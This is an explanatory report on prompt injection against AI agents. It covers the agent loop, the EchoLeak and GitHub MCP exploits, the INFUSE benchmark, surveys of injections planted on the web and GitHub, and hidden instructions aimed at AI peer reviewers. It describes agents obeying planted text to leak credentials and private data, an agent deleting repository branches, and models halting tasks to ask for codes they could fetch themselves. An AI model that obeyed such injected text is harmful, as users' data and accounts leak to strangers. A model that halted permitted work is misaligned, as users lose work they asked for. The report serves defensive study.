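# Prompt injection through tool outputs and agent-to-agent messages, and the OWASP controls against it

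## How AI agents read text and act on it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model acts on it as if it came from someone authorized to instruct it. The attack became more dangerous when developers began building agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools and act on what the tools return. A successful attack on an agent can trigger a payment or delete a file, instead of just producing bad text.

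An AI office assistant that drafts email replies might have standing instructions from its developer to be polite, write in the user's name and never promise a delivery date. When the user asks it to answer the latest message from a supplier, the software around the model combines the instructions, the request and a description of each tool the model may use into one long text, the prompt. A tool is an ordinary program, and this assistant has one that searches the mailbox, one that saves drafts and one that sends mail. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a tool's description usually gives its name, a plain-language account of what it does and a schema for the values it accepts.

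Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, laid out what happens next for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mail assistant works the same way. The model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a search for the supplier's latest email. The surrounding software runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole enlarged text back to the model. The model now asks for a draft with certain wording, the software saves it and appends a confirmation, and the model writes a closing message. With that the loop ends. By then the text in front of the model looks roughly like this:

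| Item, in order | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The developer and the tools' makers |
| "Answer the supplier's latest message" | The user |
| Request to search the mailbox | The model |
| The email that the search found | The supplier, or anyone else who can write to this address |
| Request to save a draft | The model |
| Confirmation | The mail software |

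The context window is all the text a model receives at one step, and its length is limited. In Codex, each prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so an email the agent read at the second step is still in the prompt at the twentieth and can affect every choice in between. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

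*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) treats tool results, the fourth row, as the only part of the context that comes from beyond the agent's trust boundary. A trust boundary is the point where text from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. The paper adds that tool results often contain instructions the agent ought to follow, which complicates every defence. A website may require a code that it has just sent to the user's inbox, or the supplier may ask for an order number in the reply, which a good assistant will include. A blanket rule against following instructions in tool results would stop much legitimate work, so the agent has to judge from the text alone whether an instruction serves the user's request.

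### One channel for instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with parameterized queries. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to execute it. With a parameterized query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the text is added, so the text can't become part of it.

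Willison (2022) drew this parallel when he named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and he hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difficulty to English lacking a formal grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell commands from values. The same English sentence can be an order in one place and a quotation in another.

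Developers label the parts of a prompt. Bolin lists four roles for OpenAI's models, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Special markers show where each part starts and stops, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the model receives the markers and the text between them as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and it has learned only a tendency to respect the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but says they don't create a hard security boundary.

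Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role labels affect the way models represent text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With correct labels, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no labels and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text, so the style of the text affected the result more than the labels did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probe found the least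 confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, but the confusion was measured before the model wrote anything, so it is unlikely to be an after-effect of the hijack.

Could better training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not, at least for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal pipeline. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of some piece of text and must guess which kind it is, when both kinds are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

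*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 if they are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.98 leaves an error of 1% that no method can remove. Instructions and data share a vocabulary, and a word such as "send" starts out with the same representation in both, so some overlap is certain at that first stage. This part of the argument is sound but slight, because a model judges words in context. For representations in context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap; they do not derive it. Their theorem also concerns guarantees. It rules out perfect prevention inside the shared pipeline and puts no floor under how rare failures might become. Nor does it apply where a separate program, outside the model, decides which tool calls may go ahead.

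Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar practical position in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns that comparing prompt injection to an attack on databases leads people to expect a cure. He writes that a model only ever predicts the next token. He prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", an older term in computer security for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The mail assistant may read every message and send new ones. A stranger who writes to the mailbox may do neither, but gains the use of both powers if the stranger's text steers the assistant. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should plan for the failures that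 remain. The same post notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

The earliest well-known cases were direct, meaning that the adversarial instructions were in the user's input. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, told to translate a piece of text, instead obeyed a command inside it. Willison named the attack the next day. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to this one.

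In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places adversarial instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else, so the attacker does not have to type the prompt, as in direct injection. In the mailbox example, anyone who knows the address could send a message with a passage asking the assistant to forward a contract. The user would see nothing odd in their own request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this form. It demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built for the study with GPT-4. It also mapped the routes by which injected text could reach a model: web pages retrieved by a search, incoming email, public code, and stored memory that carries an instruction from one session into the next. Attacks on deployed products have since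 confirmed that these routes work.

Direct and indirect prompt injection overlap when a user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat, unaware that it includes instructions. The text arrives in the user's turn, but an outsider wrote it. Like most researchers in the field, Narisetty and colleagues treat user input as trusted, though they concede that this can be wrong. Security depends on who wrote the text, and its appearance in the user's turn is only a rough guide to that.

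Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, though people often confuse the names, as Willison (2024) complained. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful material that the model's rules forbid, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics does little against prompt injection, because a request to forward a contract, for example, breaks no rule about harmful content and the assistant forwards contracts every week. The usage isn't fully settled. Goodside's translation examples fit neither description well, since the person typing was overriding the developer's instructions and no third party was involved. Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks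 as prompt injections, namely those in which a user's message imitates a more privileged role.

Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action: it overeagerly goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, planted instructions hijack it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The company's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction. If the mail assistant sends the contract to the wrong Anna by mistake, the harm may equal that of a hijack, and a check that blocks the outgoing message would stop both. But while mistakes occur at some rate, an attacker looks for wording that works and then reuses it.

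### Several agents at once

Larger jobs often go to a group of agents. An orchestrator divides the task, passes the parts to specialist agents and combines their results. A reviewer agent may check the work before it goes out. Shared memory, such as a notes file or database, holds facts that any agent can look up later. In the mailbox case, the orchestrator might have one agent summarise the supplier's correspondence and another find the order, then ask a reviewer to compare the draft with both.

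A peer-agent message is text that one agent sends another as a request, a result or a comment. It enters the receiving agent's context window, where its label can give it more authority than its origin warrants. Anthropic describes how a subagent, which is an agent started by another agent, receives the orchestrator's instruction in the place of the user's message, so any task that arrives that way appears fully authorised. A subagent can also read planted text midway through its work and return a result influenced by that text to the orchestrator. Narisetty and colleagues therefore list the earlier outputs of other agents and stored memory as untrusted sources, alongside web pages and email.

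Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, data sources and applications. MCP's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent discover what another offers, delegate a task to it and receive the result, even when different companies built them. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation notes that the protocol does not describe what the other company's agent does internally, including which tools it calls.

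### How researchers measure the problem

Most experiments report attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack.

In an invented example, a tester gives the mail assistant 100 tasks with clean mailboxes, and it completes 90, so its utility is 90%. The tester then plants in each mailbox a request to forward a contract and repeats the tasks. This time the assistant completes 70 tasks and forwards the contract in 25, so its utility under attack is 70% and the attack success rate is 25%. These two rates needn't add up to 100%, because the assistant can both draft the reply and forward the contract, or do neither.

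Suppose the developer then installs a filter, and the same planted texts succeed in only 2 cases out of 100. The filter's value depends partly on utility. If the assistant now completes only 60 of the clean tasks, it has become safer largely by doing less. Dhouib and colleagues observed a small version of this in models trained to resist injection. Some stopped partway through a password change to ask the user for a verification code they could have fetched themselves, even though they had been told to finish the task without help.

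The 2% also comes from a static test, which uses texts written before the filter existed. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it, usually over many rounds of trial and error. If 40 of the 100 attempts now succeed, the filter had mostly learned to recognise old attacks. Real gaps can be larger than in this invented example. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

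An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive indirect injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate of 63.0% suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some test cases and kept failing in others.

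## Instructions hidden in files and tool results

A stranger who wants the mail assistant to forward a contract succeeds only if four things happen, each with its own condition:

1. The stranger writes text where the assistant may read it. For a mailbox, this takes only the address.
2. The assistant retrieves the text while doing something the user asked for. The message has to match one of its searches, or sit in a folder it goes through anyway.
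3. The model treats part of the text as an instruction. The software has to pass that part to the model, and the model has to take it as coming from someone entitled to give orders.
4. A permitted tool does the damage. The assistant must be able to open the contract and send it out, and no check or person may stand in the way.

The attack fails if any condition isn't met, but three of the four events are features of the product. Suppliers have to be able to write in, and an assistant that couldn't search or send mail would be of little use. Only the third event is a malfunction, and developers can't inspect a model's judgement the way they inspect code.

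### Where outsiders can plant text

| Surface | Who can plant text there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anyone who can share or upload a file | When a task or search calls for the file |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | When it searches or summarises the mailbox |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors who can post there | When it searches or browses |
| Code repositories and issues | Contributors; on public projects, often any account holder | When it fixes code or sorts bug reports |
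| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker, or someone who has taken over the tool | Before it calls any tool |
| Images | Whoever supplies the picture | When it opens the file or looks at the screen |
| Stored memory | An outsider, by way of an earlier injection | In later sessions |

The middle column matters a great deal in practice. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, a project's maintainers write its introductory README file, but anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request). Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks in issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), 39 of them in issues. They found four in the READMEs of two million popular projects.

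People often can't see the planted text. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes inside a page's source, so a maintainer checking an issue doesn't see them, but an agent that fetches the raw text does. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 87% of 15,387 injections on the web were invisible to a human visitor. Some were in the headers that a server sends before a page, and others were in the page itself, in tiny letters or in the colour of the background. Looking at a page before sending an agent to it is therefore a weak precaution.

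Tool descriptions are a separate case because they enter the context window at the start, next to the developer's instructions. An attacker must control a tool to plant text in its description, but an injection can arrive in the results of a tool that works correctly and that the attacker doesn't control. A model that accepts images can read words in them, but a filter that examines only text will miss those words. The GitHub and web surveys searched only text, so they don't show how often people plant instructions in images.

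With stored memory, a successful injection can outlast the session in which it happened. For example, a planted email could lead the mail assistant to save a false note about how the user wants contracts handled. The next week, the software loads that note as one of the user's own preferences. The attacker doesn't need the email to be retrieved again, and deleting the email no longer helps. The note is also no longer labeled as coming from a stranger. Greshake and colleagues described this route in 2023, and a similar one exists in coding agents through rule files, which hold standing instructions for a project. Nakibly and Babo cite experiments in which poisoned rule files hijacked AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts. That figure is a maximum, and it provides little evidence about the average case or about memory in other products.

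### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's data, which can include the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can question it, but in 2025 the mail it searched included messages from anyone outside the organisation.

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that a single email could exploit this. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. When an employee asked Copilot about a routine matter, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email alongside internal material. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out sensitive information from its context window and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the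 information to the attacker's server. Earlier versions of the attack required the employee to click a link or accept an invitation. The final version was "zero-click" because it required neither, although the employee still had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

The attack got past four of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier that screens for injections let the email through, and Ravia considers such messages inherently hard to detect because their text could pass for instructions to the human recipient. Copilot's removal of external links from its answers also failed. A browser rule restricted where images could load from, but its approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. Copilot also left the email out of the sources it showed.

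Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. That is serious, but it does not include everything the employee could open. Ravia's phrase "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity" is also inaccurate, because the demonstration disclosed data but did not alter any.

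Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025. Microsoft completed a patch in May, and the findings came out on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to take any action, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

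The patch closed this attack, but Ravia argues that the design flaw behind it is common to assistants that retrieve external and internal material together. He calls the general fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to privileged data. Aim sold guardrails against this fault, and his article recommends them. His diagnosis is still sound, because the fault is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the unauthorised instructions coming from an email.

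### The GitHub MCP exploit

GitHub's official MCP server is a connector that lets an agent read and change a user's projects. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) described how an outsider could use it to reach private code. Invariant Labs sells scanners for this kind of attack and staged the exploit on demonstration projects it had set up.

The invented user's account held one public project and several private ones, and the agent could read them all. The attacker, who could see only the public project, opened an issue there. The user asked the agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, collected information from the private projects and put it in a pull request on the public project, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

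By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have stopped the attack then. Invariant Labs notes that many users approve all calls in advance and stop watching.

Invariant argued that a server patch alone could not fix this, because the server's code had no flaw. The server had answered requests from an account entitled to see everything it returned. Invariant recommended giving agents access only to the projects they need, and offered a rule, enforced by its own product, that restricts an agent to one project per session. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that scans tool calls involving public projects for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would probably not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate lacks the recognisable format that credentials often have.

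Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the conditions for such thefts the "lethal trifecta": the agent can access private data, it reads text from potential attackers, and it can send data out. The data left through a pull request in the GitHub exploit and through an image request in EchoLeak. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. It may not prevent other harm, because an injection that makes an agent delete files or weaken a security setting needs neither private data nor a way to send data out.

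### INFUSE: how often planted text works

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and writing technical documentation. The agent works in a sealed-off software environment, issuing one command per turn and reading the result.

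The team wrote 56 attacks. Eleven are designed to steal data, and the others to tamper with data, raise someone's privileges, disable safeguards or bring in malicious software. Some make lasting changes to the machine, such as adding a script that runs whenever a terminal opens, and these changes would remain even if the agent's memory were completely wiped. The benchmark places the attack text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives. The team assumes that the attacker prepares these in advance and has no access to the developer's prompt or the user's request.

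In one run, the agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had to remove weak cryptography from a software project. The output of its first command included a planted notice that falsely presented an access review as a required first step but left the user's task unchanged. The agent opened a file of cloud credentials, copied them into a project file, and then went back to the cryptography.

Across 26,220 attacked runs with no defence, a judge model counted an average of 19.6% as successful over 19 models. An automatic check for concrete traces, such as a modified credential, gave 15.4%. Individual models varied widely:

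| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, traces | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

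Under attack, GPT-5 finished 94.3% of the users' tasks while also carrying out about a quarter of the attackers' instructions. A user who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. Newer or larger models were not consistently safer.

INFUSE also records which of 12 kinds of surface each piece of text came through, including opened files, error messages, logs and network responses. Nguyen and colleagues published success rates by model, task and type of harm, but not by surface. It remains unclear whether an agent is more likely to follow instructions in the output of its own commands than in a file it opens. Attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time in a technical-writing task but only 4.6% in an image-processing one. In the five high-success tasks that the team examined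 closely, the agent had to explore its surroundings before acting. This is only weak evidence that exploration makes attacks more likely to succeed, because the team did not examine any low-success tasks in the same way.

The averages could be too low or too high. In a sample that people checked by hand, the judge model missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had obeyed the attacker, though that sample deliberately included many disputed cases. But the benchmark's agent is very simple, and when the team replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, only 102 worked again. Part of that drop may come from rerunning cases chosen because they had succeeded once.

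The attacks were also static, and adaptive ones tend to succeed more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in 2026 that produced more than 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against each of the 13 models entered. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate from these figures.

### Attempts in the wild

Planted instructions are already on the public web, but few try to extract secrets. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections, about ten per million addresses. They found another 3,300 or so through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Most came from the sites' own operators. Some injections in the combined collection had more than one purpose: 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for nonsense, 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or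 copyrighted material, 3,096 tried to expose bots, 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a person, and 13 tried to extract secrets.

The team then tested 100 of these injections on 13 models. Each model had to summarise every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and the injection worked in about 1.6% of them. The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text (8% for small models) and 1.1% with the original HTML. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible on the page, so the model processes it as ordinary content. But the long HTML versions also overflowed some models' context windows, so the lower HTML rate may partly reflect crashes rather than resistance. In six trials a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, and the models had no tools that could do harm.

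Google repeated its scan of archived web pages and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how many it found, so the starting number is unknown. Most looked like experiments or pranks, and few used the more advanced methods that researchers had published. Google has competing interests here, because it sells AI agents and its report also advertises its work to protect them.

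Attacks on GitHub are rarer and more targeted. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen were in projects run by large technology companies, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project used. Nine named that agent's own tools or output fields, so their writers had studied how it was set up. In July 2026, for example, someone filed a plausible bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate reports, intended to make it expose the project's access token. The most common aim was to steal secrets, in 19 cases. In eight others, the attackers tried to dictate an agent's verdict on an issue or a proposed change.

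Both researchers work for Radware, which sells security products and gains from alarming numbers. Their numbers are low, however, and they published every finding with the reason for its label. They also note that some attackers may have been security researchers, since six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for such tests. The count leaves out attacks written in plain view, so the true number is higher.

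To test whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline on five models with simulated tools. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, followed the injected instructions in eight. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, followed none. These models are newer than any in INFUSE, and the attackers had no chance to adapt their texts to them. Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, so it would not have done its ordinary work in those runs either. The small model's result matters most in practice, because projects that run an agent on every new issue have a reason to choose a cheap model.

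None of the three surveys shows that an attack succeeded against a deployed agent. Nakibly and Babo did find a live agent that followed a harmless instruction, a hidden line in a project's contribution form asking AI agents to identify themselves. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed months earlier.

### Legitimate instructions in tool results

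When an agent changes a user's password, the site's page may tell it to enter a confirmation code. That instruction comes from a third party, but it isn't a prompt injection because it isn't adversarial. An impostor's page could use the same wording, and entering the code there would hand over the account. The agent therefore has to consider what the user asked for and whether the page really belongs to the site where the user has the account.

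Nakibly and Babo faced this difficulty when they classified hidden text on GitHub. They counted text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests, regardless of who wrote it. For example, a project can configure its own sorting agent by telling it to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

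Applying that definition required information that was not in the text. A language model first labelled the items, mostly from the hidden text, the title and the project name. It marked 1,019 as attacks, but a manual review of each full item and its history confirmed only 32. Another 101 were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The model also put 11 real attacks in the wrong category.

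A rule to ignore all instructions in tool results would avoid these judgements, but it would also block useful instructions. The password change would stall, as it did in some of Dhouib and colleagues' tests. A coding agent would disregard a README that explains how to run the project's tests, and an error message that names the missing component to install. On GitHub, two thirds of the hidden text aimed at agents, 1,519 of 2,281 items, came from projects directing their own agents. Some projects use hidden notes to let one agent claim a job so that others leave it alone. In the replay, removing all HTML comments stopped every attack that had succeeded, but it would also have erased those notes.

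Nguyen and colleagues tested such a rule as a written instruction repeated after every tool result. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Utility rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. The gain probably came from runs that attacks would otherwise have disrupted, and the loss from useful guidance that the model ignored. A benchmark in which every run contains an attack will tend to overstate the rule's benefit, since most of an agent's ordinary work contains no attacks.

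The rule makes no sense for agents whose whole job is to follow outsiders' instructions. For example, the owner of a small game bot on the chat service Discord has a coding agent build features that the bot's users request, and the requests reach the agent as GitHub issues. One user attacked the bot by adding a clause to an otherwise proper request for a new command, asking that the command secretly award that user a million points.

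## When the hijacked agent is a reviewer

A reviewing agent judges material written by someone with a stake in the verdict. It may score a manuscript, triage a bug report or approve a code change. Hijacking an agent that acts through tools, such as the mail assistant, leads to a tool call that someone could block or at least notice afterwards. A hijacked reviewer only returns an "accept" that looks the same as a legitimate one.

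A reviewing agent has to read text that the author supplies, and a false verdict is enough to do the damage. A check on tool calls might stop an agent from emailing a contract out of a mailbox, but a false verdict involves no tool call to check, so only the model's judgement can prevent the attack.

### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

Some researchers who review manuscripts for journals and conferences hand the job to a language model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that a search for typical phrases found 18 such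 papers on arXiv but none on four other preprint servers.

Lin calls the count of 18 a lower bound. A keyword search finds only familiar phrases, and only in papers whose authors left them in the public version. An author could include the text in the copy that reviewers receive and delete it before posting the paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a hidden instruction that the researcher Nick Brown found in a preprint but that was missing from the journal version.

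Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate. Others defended it as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all of these instructions benefited the author, which a real trap would not need to do. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, also rejected it in a July 2025 statement that is now part of its *Publication Ethics*. ICML had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models, but it compared the instructions to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. It had found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, it did not revoke their acceptance, but it reported the authors to its board.

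Penalties have since become harsher. ICML's 2026 rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, let the conference reject all of an author's papers over one injection, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a published article that contained hidden prompts, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

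ICML also used hidden instructions to detect reviewers who relied on language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid a request in every submission to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. ICML found 795 reviews containing both phrases by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model, and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. The reviewers had evidently passed on text from a model that followed the hidden request. In tests before the deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often hidden text changes a verdict, since adding two harmless phrases is a much smaller request.

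The marks catch only careless copying. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,486 ICML reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban had used a model anyway. The marks can also make honest authors look guilty. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used similar marks in 2026. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text.

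### How much hidden text changes a verdict

At least one of the instructions found in 2025 may have had no effect. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, added it to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o already rated the papers so highly that the ratings had little room to rise. The team's own instructions generally worked.

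*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger controlled test. Twelve models reviewed each of 898 papers from three past conferences twice, once in its original form and once with a short hidden instruction added. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows how many of the papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 in their original form, as a share, received 8 or higher from the same model when the instruction was added. The study treats a score of 8 or higher as good enough for acceptance.

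| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The developer mattered more than the model's age. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, did about as badly as a Gemini model from the year before. The Gemini models were lenient even without an attack. Gemini 3 Flash gave scores of 8 or more to 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers before any attack, so its last figure is based on only about 40 papers. GPT-5.4 was a much harsher grader, but that doesn't fully explain its resistance, because the injected instruction raised its score at all in only 7% to 13% of cases.

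The study used a static attack and tested no defences. Results changed greatly when the team varied the hidden text for Gemini 3 Flash, so an author who tried several versions could do better than the results in the table.

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested whether a warning helps. Four models from 2025 or earlier each gave a verdict on 180 medical manuscripts, then reviewed them again with hidden text recommending the opposite verdict. They reversed their verdicts in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%), ranging from 57% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. When the reviewer's request included an instruction to disregard and report any planted recommendation, the rate was still 76.8%. DeepSeek-V3 recognised the hidden text in 61% of the manuscripts but reversed its verdict on all but one of the 180.

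Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warnings don't meaningfully help, but their data suggest that warnings help more against authors trying to get their own manuscripts accepted. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so most of the hidden text argued for rejection, which few authors would want. In the 77 cases where it argued for acceptance, the warning cut reversals from 58 to 31, which is still 40% of those cases. The study never gave a model the same unaltered manuscript twice, so some reversals may have been chance.

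A reviewer who ignores the model's score and uses only its list of weaknesses is not safe either. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) planted scientific flaws in versions of a urology paper and tested three small models, all older than the Claude and DeepSeek models in the Tomazini study. Hidden text cut the share of reviews that found every flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%.

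### The issue-triage agent at Cline

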